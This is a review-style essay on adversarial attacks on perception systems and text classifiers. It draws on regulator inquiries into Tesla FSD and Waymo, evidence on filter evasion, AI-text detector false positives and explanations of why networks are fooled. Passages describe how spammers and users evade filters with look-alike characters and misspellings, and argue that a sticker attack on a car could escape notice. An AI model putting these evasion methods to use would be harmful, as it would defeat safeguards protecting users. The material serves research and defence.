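The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has since investigated newer systems. The next table lists four inquiries. Three concern Tesla, including two about FSD ("Full Self-Driving"), a driver-assistance system that still requires an attentive driver. The fourth concerns Waymo's driverless taxis.

| Subject | Vehicles covered | Reported incidents | Latest reported step |
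|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD in poor visibility | 2.41 million | 9 crashes, 1 death | Upgraded in March 2026; more data requested in July |
| Tesla FSD breaking traffic laws | 2.88 million | 58 at opening, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries | Tesla's deadline to respond moved to February 2026 |
| Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones | 1,000 | 4, no crashes | Petition under review since October 2026 |
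| Waymo taxis passing school buses | 2,895 | 25 counted by schools in two cities | Review of an earlier recall opened in November 2026 |

The visibility inquiry provides the clearest evidence of a perception failure. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in glare and airborne haze involving FSD, which relies on cameras alone. The software is supposed to detect when its cameras' view is degraded and warn the driver, but in the crashes the agency reviewed, it gave no warning or gave one only just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

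Tesla has been updating the warning system, but by its own analysis the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA was still asking for information in July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

It is harder to say which part failed when FSD broke traffic laws. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists six crashes in which the car entered an intersection against a red light, in at least some cases after coming to a complete stop. The cameras might have misread the light after the car stopped, or the planning software might have moved the car forward even though the light was correctly labelled. Some drivers complained that the display showed the wrong signal, which suggests a perception error, but the investigation had only just begun. Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its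 self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the agency was looking into 62 complaints by December 2025.

Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so the agency thought the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there. Nobody has suggested that anyone caused the incidents deliberately. But if something about the intersection did confuse the software, an attacker would look for that kind of weakness, because an ordinary scene could make the same system fail repeatedly.

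The school-zone inquiry is at an even earlier stage. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition supported by three video links, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate. A car might speed past a school because it misread a sign, because its map was out of date, or because it failed to detect that the school's lower limit was in force at that hour.

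### Three reasons for passing a school bus

Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped school buses for at least three different reasons. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports that, in the case that prompted the first investigation, Waymo said its car had approached from an angle where the bus's flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. If so, the classifier never received data showing the lights or sign.

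The second reason was a decision error. Waymo had programmed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a car that had already yielded to a school bus could treat its position as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. Waymo says the sensors that detect people were working throughout.

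The third was a human error. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), also show that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

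This happened two months after Waymo finished installing the software fix, but a repair to the planning software could not have prevented the remote worker's mistake. Most of the incidents now under review also came after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA is examining whether the recall was adequate.

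Later that January, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out between two queuing cars near a school in Santa Monica. The Waymo was braking from 17 mph, and she reported minor injuries. Nothing in the preliminary findings suggests that the car misidentified her, and she may have been hidden until the last moment.

Two second-hand news accounts describe other failures that also look more like poor decisions than poor vision. In San Antonio, a Waymo car recognised that a flooded road might be too deep, slowed down and drove in anyway, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, on the news aggregator Head Topics. The article also reports that Waymo cars entered closed construction zones at least 13 times within five weeks. *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), from the Albanian news site Albeu, says that California barred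 the company from the state's freeways in November over such incidents.

### Would investigators notice an attack?

A full investigation might reveal whether an adversarial sticker caused a crash. In Tempe, investigators could see from the car's logs how the software had classified Herzberg at each stage. If a car ran a stop sign, investigators with the recorded images and the same version of the network could digitally remove a suspicious sticker and run the network on the edited images. If it then detected the sign, the sticker was probably the cause. They would still have to show that someone had designed the sticker to fool a car, since ordinary graffiti can also cause errors.

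Few crashes get that much attention. For most of them, NHTSA depends on the companies' reports. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency thinks some may have gone unreported as a result.

Outsiders see even less, because nearly all of the 55 documents then on the agency's page for the visibility inquiry were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons they had stopped. A false obstacle could make a car stop like that, but so could many ordinary faults.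 In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, again found federal records too heavily redacted for the public to learn much from them.

Witnesses may not recognize an attack either. Zhang, Chen and Xiong, in *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, showed 100 American car owners a simulated attack. In one video a car ran an altered stop sign, and in the other a dirty road patch steered it into an oncoming truck. The participants had already seen pictures of the altered sign and the patch, but on average they did not believe either failure was deliberate. The researchers think people drew on ordinary driving experience, in which a dark patch on the road is ice or water.

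Physical evidence can also disappear. An attacker can peel off a sticker, and a projected phantom leaves nothing behind. If the driver brakes in time, there is no crash to investigate.

The lack of confirmed attacks is better evidence against a large campaign than against a few isolated cases. If investigators would recognise one in ten crashes caused by an attack, they would have a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) of missing all of five such crashes, but only a 4% chance of missing all of thirty. The one-in-ten rate is a guess, and if the true rate is lower, more attacks could have gone unnoticed.

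### Evasion of text filters

Text classifiers have certainly been fooled outside experiments. Spammers have disguised words since the early spam filters and still do. In 2023 Google described messages to Gmail users that contained look-alike letters, invisible characters and stuffed-in keywords. Google replaced the part of its spam classifier that turns text into numbers with a version designed to withstand these tricks, and the classifier then caught 38% more spam. Some of that gain may come from general improvements to the classifier, but it suggests that the tricks had been working on a large scale.

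Social media users also alter words by hand to get past filters, a practice known as algospeak. They write "seggs" for "sex" and "unalive" for "kill". These substitutions are hard to stop because they are social conventions as well as misspellings. Once enough people use "unalive", readers understand it, but a filter trained on older posts may miss it.

The best evidence of harm comes from *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016), a study of 2.5 million Instagram posts from communities that promoted disordered eating. After Instagram restricted some of their hashtags, users switched to misspelt versions, which became more elaborate over time. Participation and support were 15 to 30% higher in the communities that used the altered tags, and their posts contained more material about self-harm. The misspellings may not have caused these differences, since the most committed users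 could have been the most likely to adopt them. Evading a restriction on particular tags is also much easier than fooling a neural network, but vulnerable people could still find the restricted material.

Some people evade filters without meaning to cause harm. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* and found that some used coded words because they thought the platform removed legitimate posts. They had reason to worry about wrong labels, since Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. A stricter filter would catch more abuse but would also give more innocent people a reason to use coded words.

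### People wrongly flagged as machines

Detectors of machine-written text can harm people who have not tried to fool anyone. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as machine-written. All seven flagged about a fifth of them, and at least one flagged nearly every essay. The detectors rarely made this mistake on essays by American eighth-graders.

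The likely reason is that people writing in a second language tend to use common words, which makes their prose more predictable. To test this, Liang and his co-authors asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays richer vocabulary. The share flagged fell to about 12%, which suggests that a student who wrote her own essay could make it less likely to be flagged by having a chatbot edit it. When they had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, the share flagged rose from about 5% to 57%.

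The first comparison is limited because the two groups differed in age and assigned task as well as language, and because 91 essays is a small sample. The rewriting test is stronger because it compares the same essays before and after a change in wording.

Newer detectors may be much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one. The best commercial detector made almost no errors on medium and long passages, while the open-source one wrongly flagged a large share of human writing. The 61% figure, which describes detectors from early 2023, would therefore be a poor estimate for the best ones now.

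Even a low error rate can affect many people. When Vanderbilt University switched off the AI detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, in August 2023, it pointed out that students had submitted 75,000 papers the year before. At the 1% false-positive rate that Turnitin claimed, about 750 of them could have been wrongly flagged. If chatbots wrote 100 out of 1,000 papers and the detector catches 80 of those, a 1% false-positive rate means it also flags 9 of the 900 human-written papers, so about one accusation in ten is false. At a 5% rate, it flags 45 human-written papers, and more than a third of the accusations are false.

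Universities have made such accusations. ABC News reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university disputed the total, but said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation, including every case that relied on Turnitin's detector alone. One student waited six months to be cleared. Dismissing a case doesn't prove the student was innocent, but the wait was harmful either way. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

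### Why bother with a sticker?

Some researchers doubt that anyone would use an adversarial example against a car. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign could knock the sign down or cover it. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind can also blow them over. On this view, work on nearly invisible perturbations guards against a method that real attackers wouldn't use.

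A year earlier, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) had argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* that a moving car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles, and that a pattern that fools the detector in one view usually fails in the others.

For *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined 100 phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector. They found simple tricks, such as blurred, cropped or stretched company logos, that require no surrogate model or mathematics. The same is true of the traffic cones in San Francisco.

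Lu and colleagues' objection that changing viewpoints defeat these attacks is the easiest to test, and later work has partly overturned it. The Eykholt stickers worked from many viewpoints. But nearly all the patterns designed to hide a sign failed on production cars, so an attacker who knows nothing about the car can't count on such an attack working.

The reply to Gilmer and his co-authors is that removing a stop sign and altering it have different effects. A missing sign endangers every driver, so somebody will probably report it. An altered one can look like vandalism, and people will still stop at it, so it can stay up for weeks and affect only the cars whose software it fools. If one of those cars crashes, people would naturally suspect the manufacturer first. The survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests that an attacker could escape blame this way, at least among ordinary drivers.

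Another reply is that a careless human is only one driver, while thousands of cars can run the same network, and a pattern that fools one will probably fool the rest. The repeated failures in Joppa and the violations by Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta show that shared software can repeat an error across a fleet even without an attacker. But a sticker affects only the cars that pass it, so an attacker who wants to reach a whole fleet has to put up many stickers and risk being caught each time. The company can also update every car at once after it identifies the problem, although the school bus recall shows that the first update may not be enough.

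The industry responds that cars use more information than what is on a sign. A Mobileye representative said in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) that signs with written commands would be a concern only if a car relied on a vision-language model alone. Mobileye's system checks one driving plan against others, and gives less weight to a new sign if its data shows that other cars have ignored it. An unnamed source at a self-driving company said that no production car is yet controlled by such a model alone. These safeguards should help, but Mobileye sells the system it described and gave no test results. Cars with fewer sensors also have less information to check against, as the visibility crashes show.

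Gilmer and his co-authors are probably right that an attacker who only wants a crash at a particular junction would do better to pull down the sign, which is easier and more reliable. An adversarial sticker makes more sense for someone who wants automated cars to fail without human drivers noticing. Few people are likely to want that, which may be why nobody has confirmed a case.

### Why text filters are under constant attack

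The difference between text and cars is mostly one of cost and reward. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and brings the attacker a gain of $G$. Each attempt costs $c$, and with probability $q$ he gets caught and pays a penalty of $F$. On average, an attempt is worth

$$pG - c - qF.$$

For a spammer, $c$ and $q$ are close to zero, so a tiny $p$ is enough. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured this by taking over part of a network of infected computers that sent spam. Nearly 350 million messages advertising a pharmacy led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $100 each, or one purchase for every 12 million messages and less than a thousandth of a cent in sales per message. Even if a filter stopped 99% of such messages, the spammer would still have an incentive to try new spellings on the rest.

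Someone posting abuse isn't selling anything, but he can easily try again, and he can often see whether the comment appeared. At worst, he usually loses his account. He also has few alternatives to disguising the insult, since he needs to keep it in the comment, whereas a vandal can remove a stop sign instead of altering it. Gilmer and his co-authors distinguish attacks like this, in which the attacker has to preserve some content but doesn't care whether the change is visible. They consider these attacks more realistic than nearly invisible changes to images.

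When the target is a car, nearly every term in the formula is worse for the attacker. He has to go to the location, can rarely see what the software detected, and risks prosecution for injuring or killing someone. It is also hard to profit from making a stranger's car run a stop sign.

That could change, because thieves would have a reason to stop a driverless van full of parcels. On a quiet road, a thief could do this by making the van detect an obstacle that isn't there, though an ordinary traffic cone might also work.

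## Why are networks fooled?

Researchers do not agree on why small changes fool neural networks, but four explanations have experimental support, and more than one can be true. They concern how small changes add up, the errors networks already make on noisy pictures, patterns in the training data that people cannot see, and how networks pack many concepts into a small space.

### Small changes that add up

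Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are fooled because they behave almost linearly over short distances, so the effects of many tiny changes to the input add up. The success of their fast gradient sign method supports this explanation, because the method changes the input in a single straight step, which would usually fail if the network's response curved sharply.

This explains how an attack can work, but not why training leaves a network vulnerable to it. In the toy classifier with 10,000 pixels and weights of ±0.01, the attack moved the score by 1. But if half the weights are positive, a picture that is white where the weights are positive and black where they are negative would score 50, so the attack would barely matter. The same is true of larger pictures, because the score of such a picture and the effect of the attack both grow in proportion to the number of pixels.

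The attack therefore works only if real pictures score low compared with what the weights would allow. Stevinson and colleagues similarly argue that linearity lets an attacker follow the gradient, but that the vulnerability depends on which directions the network is sensitive to. The linear argument doesn't explain why training makes a network sensitive to changes that people ignore.

### Errors in noise

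*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that mistakes on random noise and mistakes on adversarial changes are the same problem, even though networks tolerate random noise much better. If a network makes even rare mistakes on noisy copies of a picture, it probably also makes mistakes on pictures very close to the original.

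The argument treats each picture as a point in space, with one coordinate for each colour value. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so they have 3,072 coordinates. Suppose that random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ shifts every coordinate, and that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Movement parallel to the boundary then makes no difference. Only movement straight towards it matters, and in that one direction the noise follows an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the network misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, the distance from the original picture to the nearest error must be

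$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that cuts off the lowest share $\mu$. For an error rate of 1%, that point is −2.33. With noise of 0.1, the nearest error is therefore only 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy is $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} = 5.54$ away, because the noise accumulates over all the coordinates. An attacker who heads straight for the boundary needs less than a twentieth of that distance.

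The formula also shows why testing with noise can't rule out adversarial examples. If the network made one error in a million noisy copies instead of one in a hundred, the nearest error would still be only 0.48 away. For the nearest error to be 1 away, the error rate would have to fall to about one in $10^{23}$, which nobody could measure.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They found the noise level at which each network got 1% of the noisy copies wrong, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. For most test pictures, the distance they found was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would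 be at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But when the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an error labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024.

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that applies to boundaries of any shape. If a network misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, at least half of those copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary is the best case, because it keeps errors as far away as the theorem allows. The theorem covers only noisy pictures. A clean picture could in principle be further from any error, so the evidence for clean pictures comes from the measurements.

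If errors from attacks and errors from noise have the same source, reducing one should reduce the other, and it mostly did. Training on noisy pictures moderately improved resistance to attack. Adversarial training, or training on attacked pictures with their correct labels, reduced errors on noisy ones. But both methods made networks worse at classifying pictures with simulated fog or altered contrast. On the most severe contrast change, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network got 55.3% of the pictures right, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one. A carmaker therefore couldn't assume that a network trained to resist attacks would also work better in bad weather.

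One network adversarially trained on handwritten digits didn't fit the pattern at all. It resisted small attacks but did no better in noise, because its boundary was far from flat. The explanation also doesn't account for why networks make errors in noise in the first place. Training on noisy pictures doesn't remove these errors. One network trained this way got 99.9% of its noisy training pictures right, but only 77.5% of new pictures with the same noise.

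### Patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a reason for the sensitivity that the linear argument takes for granted. Training rewards a network for accuracy, so the network will use any pattern that predicts the label, even one a person couldn't see. If a small change can reverse such a pattern, an attacker can use that change to fool the network.

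They define a feature $f$ as a rule that turns a picture into a number, such as how furry the picture looks, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker may make:

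$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature can be useful but fail the second test. If the average in the first formula is 0.3 and the attacker can shift the feature by 0.5, the average drops to −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong label.

A calculation shows why a network would rely on such a feature. Suppose a classifier uses two measurements of each picture. The coarse one averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The fine one averages only +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, but its standard deviation is just 0.05. Alone, the coarse measurement is right 84% of the time and the fine one 98%. The best combination multiplies the fine measurement by 40 and the coarse one by 1, and it is right 98.7% of the time.

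If an attacker can shift each measurement by up to 0.2, the coarse average for cats falls from 1 to 0.8, and the fine one falls from 0.1 to −0.1. The combined classifier, which is more accurate when there is no attack, drops to about 8% accuracy, while a classifier that ignored the fine measurement would still be right 79% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues prove more generally that, for bell-shaped data like this, the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between how the attacker measures a change, which treats all directions alike, and the natural spread of the data, which is much narrower in some directions than in others.

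### Learning from wrong labels

To show that real pictures contain useful features of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on labels that looked wrong to people:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a target label, such as "cat".
2. Change the picture very slightly, until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered picture "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
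4. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on the result.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

The second network classified most of the ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when the target labels were random. It should have learned nothing useful from the adversarial changes if they were meaningless quirks of the first network. The next table gives the accuracy on ordinary test pictures for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet.

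| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, target label fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, which is the hardest test, every dog might be labelled "cat" and every cat "ship". A network that learnt from the visible shapes would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The network's accuracy was 43.7%, where guessing would give 10%, so it learnt a good deal from the tiny changes even though the visible content was paired with the wrong labels.

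A companion experiment removed the non-robust features instead. The researchers used an adversarially trained network to build a new version of every training picture. They started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the network's last internal layer responded as it had to the original. Ordinary training on the new pictures produced a network that was accurate and resisted attacks fairly well. When the researchers built the pictures with an ordinary network, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, though in this case a robust network had to filter the data first.

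### Replies to the experiment

Gabriel Goh asked whether the altered pictures with random labels contained faint traces of robust features. According to Ilyas and colleagues, he found that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the fixed-label version, because the robust features there point to the wrong class.

Goh also showed that the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is too loose. Combining a useful, robust feature with a fragile one that predicts nothing can produce a feature that meets the definition. Ilyas and colleagues accept this gap, but reply that a network trained only on such combinations would have failed on ordinary pictures, and theirs did not.

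Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary pictures. Some adversarial examples are therefore closer to quirks of one network than to useful patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues agree that non-robust features need not be the only cause of adversarial examples, but argue that a network will remain vulnerable as long as its training lets it use those features.

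*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are really useful. The accuracies in the table show that these features help a network classify real pictures when it learns from labelled examples, as these networks did, but leave open whether they would help a model that learns in another way.

### More features than room

The other three explanations cover little of what happens inside the network. A layer of a network represents an input as a list of numbers, and researchers usually model each feature as a direction in the space of those numbers. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents 100 features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap usually does little harm, because most features are absent from any one input and so rarely interfere with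 each other.

If feature $i$ is present with strength $a_i$ and has the direction $v_i$, scaled to length 1, the layer holds the sum $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. To read feature $j$, the network measures how far $h$ extends along $v_j$. As Stevinson and colleagues write it,

$$v_j^{\top} h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j^{\top} v_i).$$

The first term is the feature itself. The sum is interference from all the other features, each multiplied by its direction's overlap with $v_j$. The overlap is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones.

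Suppose 50 features each overlap the target feature by 0.1, and an attacker shifts each of them by 0.05. Each shift adds only 0.005 to the target's reading, but together they add 0.25. Shifting the target feature itself by 0.05 would add only 0.05. If the 50 shifts had random signs, they would typically change the reading by about 0.035. Small shifts to many features add up in the same linear way as small changes to many pixels.

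Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain that networks can learn to filter out ordinary interference by subtracting a fixed amount from each reading and treating any result below zero as absent. If the network in this example subtracted 0.1, it would remove the random 0.035 but not the attacker's 0.25. The attack could then repeat at the next layer. They think this may also explain why adversarial changes look like noise, since the attacker nudges many features that share only their overlap with the target.

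### From toy models to ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 versions, varying how often each feature was present. When features were rarer, the networks stored more of them, and attacks did more damage. In one version of the test, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. The relationship was less regular under a gradient attack. Vulnerability dropped for a while when the networks began storing features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

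Making features rarer also changes the inputs, which could affect vulnerability in other ways. Gorton and Lewis expect this to reduce the effect they measured. They also ran the experiment in reverse. When they used adversarial training to make the networks more robust, without changing how often the features appeared, the amount of superposition fell.

Researchers can't measure the overlap directly in a full-sized network because nobody knows its complete list of features. Gorton and Lewis instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a long list of learned directions. They applied it to versions of ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with different amounts of adversarial training. Activity in the more robust versions was easier to rebuild, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Attacks by projected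 gradient descent raised the average number of active entries in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if the attacks worked by nudging many features at once, but the one-step attack left the number almost unchanged, at 128.

Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Their experiments support a weaker claim, as they partly acknowledge. They could not vary the amount of superposition in ResNet18 and measure the effect on its robustness, so they cannot say how much of its vulnerability comes from superposition.

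### Predicting the attack

Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which the attack is predictable. Each number in the input is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. The researchers can therefore recalculate the correct answer after an attack, without assuming that a person would still agree with it. The network has to represent the classes in a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes.

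If $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions from which the network reads the true class and the wrong one, the best perturbation of a given size satisfies

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

The team compared this prediction with the perturbations that projected gradient descent found. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about 0.

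This match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. Because the network is linear, the formula is the gradient of the wrong class's score minus the true class's score, so a gradient attack should follow it whether or not the directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also caution in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the formula alone does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

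In the control experiments, when the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network stored the classes at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Adding classes while keeping the layer the same size steadily reduced robustness. When the researchers forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

They then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and three other collections of small pictures, with a narrow layer just before the output. In one example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The networks with a two-dimensional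 layer classified only 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly.

Networks without a deliberately narrow layer may also have this problem, because weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, can make a wide layer use only a few of its dimensions. When the team increased the penalty, the number of dimensions the layer effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

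But Shi and colleagues point out that the CIFAR-10 networks' resistance to attack stayed low and roughly constant. Attacks still worked when the final layer had little overlap. The attacks may have used overlaps in earlier layers, or something else. Stevinson and colleagues themselves describe superposition as sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

### Does robustness require less superposition?

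If superposition is the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it in every network. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it does not. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted how many features a layer effectively uses. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activity, the count is

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

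The count $F$ is 50 when activity is spread evenly over 50 features and near 1 when it is concentrated in one feature. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition.

The effect of adversarial training depended on how hard the task was for the network. The number of effective features up to doubled when the network had to separate two classes, but fell by up to 60% with ten. Larger networks tended to add features and smaller ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers rose up to fourfold. Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and forces it to drop some when it doesn't.

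These results may not conflict with those of Gorton and Lewis. Sorting ImageNet images into 1,000 classes is much harder than sorting CIFAR-10 images into ten, so a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet could well be short of capacity. The toy models certainly were, since they had 100 features in 20 dimensions. Bereska and colleagues would expect superposition to fall in both cases.

The finding rules out a simple rule that robust networks always have less superposition. A weaker version could still be true, because the damage depends on how features overlap as well as on how many there are. Gorton and Lewis found that toy models with the same amount of superposition could differ in robustness. Adversarial training might therefore protect a network by rearranging its features, even while adding new ones. If so, researchers can't test the explanation by counting features and would need to measure the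 overlaps.

Shi and colleagues doubt that current tools measure superposition well in trained networks. Sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values can score almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. A robust network might also be easier to reconstruct for reasons unrelated to superposition. Even the control in which all 1,000 attacks failed used a wider layer, which added capacity as well as removing overlap. A better test would reduce the overlap without changing the network's size or performance, then attack the network. The survey found no method for doing this and concludes that nobody has yet established how common the mechanism is in deep networks.

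### Which explanations can hold together?

Most of the explanations are compatible, because they describe different parts of the same failure. A network could learn a non-robust feature from its data, store it in a direction that overlaps with those of other features, and respond almost linearly when an attacker shifts it. The same weakness would also cause occasional errors on noisy inputs. The explanations differ more clearly in what they predict about transfer.

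| Explanation | When an attack on one network should fool another |
|---|---|
| Linearity | When their gradients point in similar directions |
| Errors in noise | No clear prediction, since two networks with the same error rate can make different errors |
| Non-robust features | When both have learnt the same fragile patterns from similar data |
| Superposition | When both have arranged their features in similar ways |

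Ilyas and colleagues tested their prediction by training each of five network designs on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50, with the fixed wrong labels. The designs that learnt most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's result fits the prediction too. He had designed his adversarial examples not to transfer, and new networks could not learn from them.

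Stevinson and colleagues tested the superposition prediction in their toy task by changing which inputs often occurred together. A network tends to arrange features that occur together so that they interfere less with each other, and stronger patterns in the data therefore leave it fewer good arrangements. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the inputs came in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When the links extended across all the classes, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% transferred.

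Both explanations therefore trace transfer back to the data, but they differ on whether a larger network would help. Extra room won't remove non-robust features, because the fragile patterns will still predict the label, but it could in principle let the network store its features separately instead of in superposition. Each problem can cause vulnerability without the other. The cat and dog example has only two measurements, so it needs no compression. In the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, the inputs contain no fragile patterns, and attacks work only because the network has too little room.

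For real pictures, the result of training on wrong labels favours the explanation based on non-robust features. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain this result, because the altered pictures would contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. They did not test this, and interference alone does not explain the result. An attack might make one network see a dog as a cat by slightly changing features that only overlap with "cat" inside that network. A new network could learn to recognise real cats from those changes only if the same features also tended to appear in real pictures of cats.

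### How far the evidence reaches

These experiments used toy models and image classifiers, and many of the pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet photographs are larger, but the networks still had to give each one a single label. None of the studies tested a system that finds objects in video, combines camera and lidar data, or tracks a sign as a car approaches. The stickers on stop signs also don't fit the usual assumption that changes to the image are tiny.

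The results could still apply to driving. Patterns built using YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN rarely fooled production cars, and both non-robust features and superposition could explain why. The cars' networks may have learnt from different pictures, and so picked up different fragile patterns or arranged their features differently. Projected phantoms need a different explanation, because the network recognises those pictures correctly.

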